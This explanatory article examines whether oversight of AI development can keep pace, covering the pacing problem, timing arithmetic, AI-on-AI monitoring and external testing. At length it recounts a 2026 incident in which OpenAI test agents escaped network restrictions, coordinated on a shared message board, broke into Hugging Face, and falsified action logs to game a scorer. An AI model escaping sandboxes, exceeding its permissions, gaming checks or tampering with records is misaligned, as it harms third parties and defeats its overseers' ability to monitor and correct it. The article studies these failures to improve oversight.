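# Whether oversight of AI development can keep pace with it in real time

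## What it means to oversee AI development while it is under way

Overseeing a technology means examining how people build and use it, with the standing to ask questions and press for changes. Most oversight is retrospective, meaning that it judges what people have already done. A court hears a claim about a product that has hurt somebody, for example, or an inquiry reconstructs an accident. Concurrent oversight examines development while its next steps can still change. The open question about advanced AI is whether anyone can manage concurrent oversight, and which institutions would make it possible.

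The question became more pressing in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that month that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

There are reasons to expect that outsiders could keep up with AI development. Building a large model takes months and involves a series of decisions along the way, and bank supervisors have long examined banks while they continue to operate. The reasons for doubt are about as clear. The work happens inside private companies, and much of what an examiner would want to know about a model can be learned only once it exists. By the time the examiner has finished, the company may be well into building the next model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reported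 that outside evaluators currently get access at the companies' discretion, while legal requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape.

### From pretraining to release

Companies build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, in overlapping stages. The first is pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network to predict the next fragment a little better. This can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. At the beginning there is no model to test, so an outsider could examine only the company's plans for how much computing power to use, which data to train on, and how to protect the model from theft. Later the outsider could test checkpoints, the partly trained copies that developers save along the way.

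The simplest time to intervene is before a training run starts. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an independent supervisor authority to halt any training run above a stated threshold of computing power. But Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that that year's striking gains came largely without larger training runs. A supervisor who monitored only the size of runs would therefore have missed much of what changed.

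In their account, most of the change came in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, while the developer's software scores each attempt and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Unlike in pretraining, where it only predicts, the model takes actions in this stage. It may write and run code, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. An examiner could read the tasks, the scoring rules and the logs of the model's actions, and could ask for different tasks, a tighter sandbox or a halt.

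A model can also harm other people before its release. Between May and July 2026, during OpenAI's internal training and testing, agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got past network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model in its own work, often before the public has heard of it. Outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* discusses the findings of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement: AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.) It reports that Anthropic's records included test scores for three internal models better than anything the public had seen. Companies also use such models for parts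 of model-building itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks that involved launching them. An examiner at this stage would want to know which systems a model can reach and who reads its logs, and could press the company to narrow the model's permissions. If the examiner arrives only at release, the model may already have helped to build the next one.

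Release is the easiest stage to examine, because anyone with an account can test the product. The developer can still delay the product, restrict it to certain customers or withdraw it. But it cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because others then have copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release is also the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. An outsider who can vote only on the release must accept all the earlier ones, such as which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor.

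### Looking, and being able to change something

People who call for oversight tend to conflate three things that can each exist without the others. Collective reflection is people asking together whether to continue a project, and on what terms. Oversight in the narrower sense is comparing what the developer is doing with a plan, a rule or an expectation. Control is the ability to change the outcome.

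Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires identifiable people or institutions who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome", and who must answer for any failure to do so. They distinguish technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor and stop the system, from institutional control, which concerns whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do it. Technical control is of little use without institutional control, for example when the only person allowed to press a working off switch learns of the problem a month late.

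METR's stay at Anthropic is an example of checking without control. Its researchers saw a great deal of internal data and published a conclusion, but outside evaluators can currently only examine and warn. They cannot stop anything. Even the warning was limited, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the public version on the ground that it could help competitors. Control without checking also happens, as when an executive has the power to halt a training run but doesn't know when to use it because no engineer brings bad news. Reflection is the least clearly defined of these activities, and there is disagreement about whether people can do it properly during the work rather than before or afterwards.

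Oversight can be retrospective, concurrent or anticipatory. In anticipatory oversight, people try to judge a technology before anyone builds it, using forecasts and analogies with older technologies. The boundaries between the three depend on which decision the oversight is meant to affect. A test of a finished model comes too late to change the training run that produced it, but it may come in time to inform the decision to release it. It may also come too late for the next model, if the company has already begun training that one with the same method. Calling an examination concurrent therefore makes little sense without naming the step it could still affect.

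This dependence on the next step makes a backlog dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish two durations for every new generation of model: the time it took to build, from the start of training to readiness for release, and the time an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed beforehand. They are concerned about review debt, the unresolved findings about one generation that a developer carries into building the next. They do not claim that review must be faster than building, or that anything special happens when the two take equal time. A short review can leave a large debt if the reviewers defined the questions narrowly enough to finish on time, while a long one does little harm if the company waits for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game both numbers, and concede that the theory they draw on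 does not establish that their scheme would work.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology described the underlying difficulty, known as the pacing problem, well before large language models: technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that regulators faced successive waves of technical change, including robotics and biotechnology.

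Tekla Emborg applied Marchant's argument to the European Union in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still working on the Act, and they spent the last weeks of negotiation in 2023 arguing over how to cover models that its drafters had not foreseen. Bodies that only advise have the same problem. The first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for policymakers backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio and colleagues were publishing an interim update because a yearly report could no longer keep up with the changes.

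According to Emborg, such a gap can be closed by making oversight faster or development slower. She concentrates on faster oversight, which lawmakers control more directly and companies resist less, but she objects to dismissing slower development without considering it. A regulator that can change the scope of a law by itself reacts sooner than a parliament, but fewer elected people have agreed to what it does. In the EU, however, the Parliament and the Council can object to such changes or take the power back.

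David Collingridge, of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, identified a different obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is extensively developed and widely used, and by then it is entrenched, so changing it is expensive and slow. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, recurs on a smaller scale in the stages of building a model. Before pretraining, the developer can alter anything but knows little about what the model will do. After release, the developer knows much more, but it now has customers, which makes the model harder to change.

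Collingridge's dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, although the policy analyst Adam Thierer has called it simply a restatement of that problem with more stress on its social causes. The pacing problem concerns the relative speeds of technology and regulation, so a fast enough regulator would solve it. Collingridge's dilemma could arise even with a slow technology and a fast regulator, if the important facts emerge only through use and use makes the technology hard to change. Faster institutions help with it only if they can also learn something early.

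AI becomes entrenched partly through spending. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to 517 billion US dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, so much of the spending will be hard to reverse whatever an examiner finds in 2027.

One response to the dilemma is to forbid a technology until its developers can show that it will do no harm. Collingridge preferred to keep decisions reversible, an approach he later called intelligent trial and error. Under it, decision-making stays decentralised, engineers choose flexible designs, and innovation proceeds in steps small enough for people to learn from each one before an error does much damage. For AI, this would favour releasing a model to a few customers before everyone, and offering access through the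 developer's own servers before publishing the weights.

Learning from mistakes works only when the mistakes are survivable. For decisions whose mistakes cannot be corrected, Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain the decision before its consequences become irreversible.

### When a response comes in time

Whether oversight came in time is a matter of comparing two durations. The response delay is the time from the first sign of a problem to effective action, and it has four parts: noticing the sign, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. The time left to act runs from the same first sign to a step that nobody can undo, or can undo only at great cost. Write R for the response delay and T for the time left to act:

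R = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting

Oversight is in time if R < T.

Suppose a model in training does something odd, and its developer plans to publish the weights 60 days later. An engineer finds the log entry after 10 days. The team needs another 40 to work out what it means, the managers take 12 to agree on a halt, and the halt takes 3 to carry out. R, the total, is 65 days, so the oversight fails by 5 days even though everyone did their job. If the company had planned to publish on day 90, the same people working at the same speed would have succeeded.

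Both clocks start when the sign appears, whether or not anyone is looking. This matters because understanding a sign can take longer than seeing it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but its meaning became clear only through an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the interval between a signal and an adequate assessment of it is worth recording in its own right, though they do not treat this case as a general estimate of how long checking takes.

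The remedies above all help satisfy the inequality, either by reducing R or by increasing T. Nimbler regulators and better monitoring reduce R. So does a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which an activity must halt or undergo review, because much of the decision is made before the sign appears. Slower development and reversible designs increase T. In practice nobody knows T exactly until it has run out, which is a reason to leave a margin between R and T.

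The technology keeps changing while people respond to it. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a response delay of L months. When d = 4, the measure grows by a factor of about 1.4 during a 2-month delay and by a factor of 8 during a 12-month delay. To act before the measure has grown by a factor g, people must respond in less than d × log₂ g months. When d = 4, they have about 2.3 months to act before it has grown by half.

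The formula 2^(L/d) indicates how out of date a finding may be by the time someone acts on it, but it is based on a measure of capability, not danger. A model's score can rise eightfold on tasks that threaten nobody, and a small rise can be enough to let a model break into a system that it could not break into before. The harm depends on who has access, what the model connects to and how good the safeguards are, and the formula includes none of these.

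### How fast the models are changing

The value of d in most discussions comes from METR. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, as measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model would complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

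p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The figure describes the difficulty of tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours at a stretch, and generally finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

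How quickly h doubles depends on which years and which tasks go into the estimate. METR's older figure, for models since 2019, was about seven months. With its larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Others have landed in between. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reckoned on about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had been working with a median of 5.5 months; Kokotajlo cut his to 4 and Lifland his to 4.5, partly because newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend. For an overseer the choice hardly matters over two months and matters a great deal over a year:

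| Doubling time | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.6 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible systematic error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might change the doubling time.

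Equal proportional increases in time horizon do not always represent equal progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range. This therefore affects the early part of the trend more than recent models, whose horizons run to hours (METR calls its own readings above 16 hours unreliable).

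A broader objection is that tidy test tasks make the models look more capable than they are on real work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's published figures support his claim that horizons are shorter, since its agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October. The figures are less reassuring about the rate of growth. The agents completed 23% of those tasks in March, and 35% of tasks twice as long by October. At that low level of reliability, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in about seven months. An overseer who trusts only data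 from real work would therefore use something like the bottom row of the table for what agents can sometimes do, and a slower rate for what they do reliably.

The latest estimates suggest that d may be shrinking. In its November report on Anthropic, METR's best guess was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), at least on easily measured tasks. If that is right, a formula with a constant d understates the growth during a long delay. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR staff later that month, reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

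The lead in AI capabilities also changes hands quickly. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, the median leading model has held first place for about seven weeks. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon test on a single model, which fits within that span, but its review inside Anthropic took 11 weeks.

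## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 and OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and nobody there knew about it for about a week. OpenAI later published a dated log of events and let outside researchers read the agents' records, so readers can work out how long each part of the response took.

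The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model receives software with a known weakness and must produce a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that the company never planned to release. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that was also used in the test. Oversight that begins at release would not have covered the prototype.

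### From the first message to the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report, the events began on 8 May, when an agent in a reinforcement learning training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent searched at length for another way to get the documents, failed, and left a stray file in an internal service that many agents shared. On 12 May an agent in a different run, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note in the same service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service served as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the unauthorised traffic.

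A month later, on 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The people repairing it found that an unknown actor had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

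By the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new message board inside the rebuilt service, and some had reached the internet again. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks when the first board existed, so the behaviour persisted after that board was removed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July roughly 1,200 had used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, in which agents ran code on the company's servers, obtained internal credentials and copied private code.

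Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It went public on 16 July and told the police, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff could reconstruct the intruder's actions in some detail from more than 17,000 recorded events, a figure given in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

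Two days later another alert went off at OpenAI. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In that conversation, OpenAI learned of the attack and Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

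### Where the 68 days went

If the first sign was the message of 12 May and the irreversible step was the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face, which happened early on 11 July according to OpenAI's log, then the time left to act was 60 days. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, so its response delay was 68 days and it acted eight days late.

One could reasonably start from an earlier sign, such as a file that agents wrote to the shared service on 20 April. That would add 22 days to both durations, but OpenAI would still have been eight days late. The starting point affects only how the delay divides into parts.

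The team noticed the messages and the traffic 14 days after 12 May, and understanding them took another 54 days. Responders then took under six hours to decide and act, from an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July to the first stopped runs at 17:37. They started before they knew about the link to Hugging Face, and so before they had understood everything.

This division makes the delay look like one long spell of puzzlement, which is a little misleading. OpenAI had several chances to act in time, and they failed in different ways:

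| Date | What staff at OpenAI saw | What they did | Time before or after the first leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Messages between agents and unauthorised internet access | Did not grasp the significance | 46 days before |
| 27 June | An alert, traced to agents in a cyber evaluation | Let the evaluation continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of the shared service | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later | 6 days before |
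| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluations the same day | 8 days after |

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call responders came across the message board and knew roughly what was going on, but made the wrong decision. The problem on 5 July was that this information had not reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who OpenAI says were still unaware of the board.

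Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Part of the reason engineers with full access to the systems took so long is probably that the early signs resembled a routine problem. Models in training often find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI's engineers were used to finding and patching such tricks. Scanning a network during a hacking test also looks much like a normal part of the test.

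Simply counting incidents would not have helped much either. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly flat, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

The same review found that agents were increasingly probing their environments for tools they had not been given. In some cases this had raised their scores, so training had reinforced it.

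OpenAI also had no team that was clearly responsible for the problem. Its security staff dealt with intrusions and its alignment researchers dealt with misbehaving models, and the incident involved both. The company has since promised to specify which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who has the authority to stop an activity, which suggests that none of this was clear in June.

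In July the responders treated what they found as a software fault. They repaired it competently, then returned the system to agents that had learned to look for faults. This incident shows that review debt can build up within days, during the testing of a single model.

Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's obligations to its nonprofit parent, asked where the company's own overseers were. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to halt a release, and its chair has testified that it formally requested a delay twice. But its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has dedicated staff to supervise the company. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, without which it could not have used its authority to respond to them.

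### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up to assess the evidence on AI, devoted its first brief to the incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's summary published on 21 September, co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long associated with losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together in a real system.

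The panel interpreted the incident in two ways. The first interpretation was that people overlooked basic security practices and safeguards had fallen behind capabilities. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, described failures "in several layers at once", from network isolation to monitoring and response. Better engineering and a quicker response would address much of that.

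The panel considered the second reading more serious. Current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. In that case, speed is only part of the problem, because a safeguard designed today may stop working once agents can understand and plan around it.

OpenAI called the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. The impossible tasks clearly mattered. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

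Still, "rare" is hard to reconcile with some of OpenAI's evidence. Its reviewers found similar behaviour in several training runs, and Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying "related incidents have been happening for a while". Anthropic soon found incidents of its own.

The evidence on concealment is more mixed. Agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, but both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to mislead human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring, though perhaps not very, because companies plan to hand more of the reviewing to automated systems.

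The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat uncertainty about one as reassurance. It published an advance unedited version 70 days after the attack ended. This was quick for an international body, but OpenAI had restarted its largest training run more than three weeks earlier.

### Three researchers and 1,200 agents

The outside investigation tested how quickly independent people can make sense of such an incident. In late July METR called for independent inquiries into misbehaving agents. It acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to a narrow inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,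 were to spend two days at the company's offices.

Two days was not enough, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report and four weeks after the agreement. During the first two visits they worked mainly from about 285 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what individual agents had reasoned and done. OpenAI had selected these by searching for traces of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a set of 1,196 transcripts that covered nearly all of the agents on the main board.

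The extra time changed what they understood, sometimes in basic ways. At first they thought a recurring label in the messages referred to a phase of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. If they had published after the first visit, as planned, they would have mistaken one of the main coordinators for a project phase.

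The investigators had too much material to read themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was two million, the set contained around two billion words, and one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 60 working years to finish it. At the highest processing rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, software could process the whole set once in under seven minutes.

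So they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They took no payment. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't make the most important findings prominent.

Wijk and colleagues openly report errors by their analysis agents. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second opinion, a different analysis agent suggested that the third might have overstated the concern.

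GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators had asked a model to judge conduct that copies of it had taken part in. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no human team could have done the work in the time available.

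OpenAI described the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. If the outside researchers are right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

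The terms of the investigation also limited it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it capped verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning at thirty. The investigators said that, except where noted, these cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they made some judgement calls partly with the aim of not deterring companies from inviting outsiders in.

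A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

The limit on scope was the most damaging for judging how long OpenAI took to respond. The agreement covered the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July, but not the signs from May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's handling of the incident. The dates in the table above therefore rely on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood could tell the public almost nothing about why OpenAI had not stopped the agents in June, though they could say a good deal about what the agents did in July.

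### Using AI to monitor AI

If people need weeks to read what agents do in a weekend, an obvious proposal is to have other AI systems monitor the agents continuously. The usual method is chain-of-thought monitoring. A model working on a hard task generally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a second model checks that reasoning and the actions for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI already used such monitors, mainly on its own staff's coding agents, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the attack.

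OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity and to page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

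The second half of this plan may matter more than the monitoring. On 27 June, people promptly investigated an alarm raised by a tool and let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Faster detection alone would have changed very little that day, whereas the new rule would have required them to show that the alarm was false.

A response within the new limits could have made a difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, so the response would have come by about 13:03. By 14:43, almost three hours before anyone began stopping the runs, agents had read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI.

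OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made the estimate, and it says hindsight helped it improve its searches for this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of incident would be a fairer test.

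Anthropic's experience suggests how rare the events that a monitor must find are. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had these records but noticed the incidents only when a competitor's announcement prompted it to look. This oversight was retrospective and came too late for the organisations concerned.

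Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. Suppose a monitor caught all four, each in a single transcript, and wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand. It would raise 141 false alarms and four real ones, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. If each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would need around 72 hours in total, which a large company could manage. But a frontier developer runs far more agents, and OpenAI's own review after the incident covered millions of runs. At the same error rate, each million runs would produce a thousand false alarms. Staff would then be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive or to dismiss alarms after a glance.

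The reliability of the records is also in question. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded result of some action in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. These falsifications were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The agents made no effort to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read only their actions would have been easier to fool than one that also read their reasoning.

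That advantage may not last, because it depends on models continuing to write their reasoning in words that a monitor can follow. Even in this incident, the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. In September, Not For Private Gain passed on a rumour that Astra, OpenAI's next model, used a technique that made it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If the rumour is right, OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning while making that reasoning harder to follow.

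Independent safeguards would reduce dependence on any single monitor. OpenAI found that its production set-up for ChatGPT, including its standing instructions to the model, could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It had left out such protections to measure what the models could do without them. There is good reason to test models that way, but it means a developer knows the least about the versions of a model with the fewest restraints, and those runs probably need the closest monitoring.

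### Stopping and restarting

OpenAI's first stops were narrow, and even these took a while to complete. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the prototype's family of models was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the first runs stopped, it found one more copy from the same family still running with little traffic. A developer needs a full inventory of what it is running to make a halt complete.

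On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did this because of the Hugging Face incident and a preliminary finding that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical. The company promised new safeguards and an update to those rules.

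OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, two days after the investigations came out, so the findings could at least have informed the restart. OpenAI had also set conditions for bringing back individual workloads, including restricted networks, monitoring and review.

Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was inventing its safeguards as it needed them. The criticism seems fair, because OpenAI's rules, which dated from April 2025, were meant to settle safeguards in advance but did not say what protections a model at the critical level would require. Still, OpenAI gave up some weeks of training although no regulator had ordered it to, and the pause gave its engineers time to make repairs before the next run added to the problem.

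Another escape followed less than a month later. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

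If the 20 September event triggered the company-wide halt, OpenAI took at most five days to act, compared with 68 days for a much narrower halt in July. However, the new safeguards had not prevented the escape.

At the end of the month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised.

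OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that any public claim to be in control should include a named person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested. By September OpenAI had used such a stop, but its condition for resuming was its own confidence, which nobody outside the company can measure. Earlier that month it had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that commitment gave them no power to prevent a run from restarting.

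## Government and independent testing of new models

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer often gives government institutes and independent organisations access to it, and their staff test it on set tasks and report the results. Most of the training is over by then, but the developer can still postpone the release or change its terms.

Three of the best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR. The first two are government bodies, but none of the three can require a developer to provide a model for testing.

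### Access by consent

The UK institute, a directorate of the country's science ministry, dates from November 2023. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill.

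In September 2026 that goodwill came to depend on a third party, the US government. The institute said in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations. Reports emerged later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

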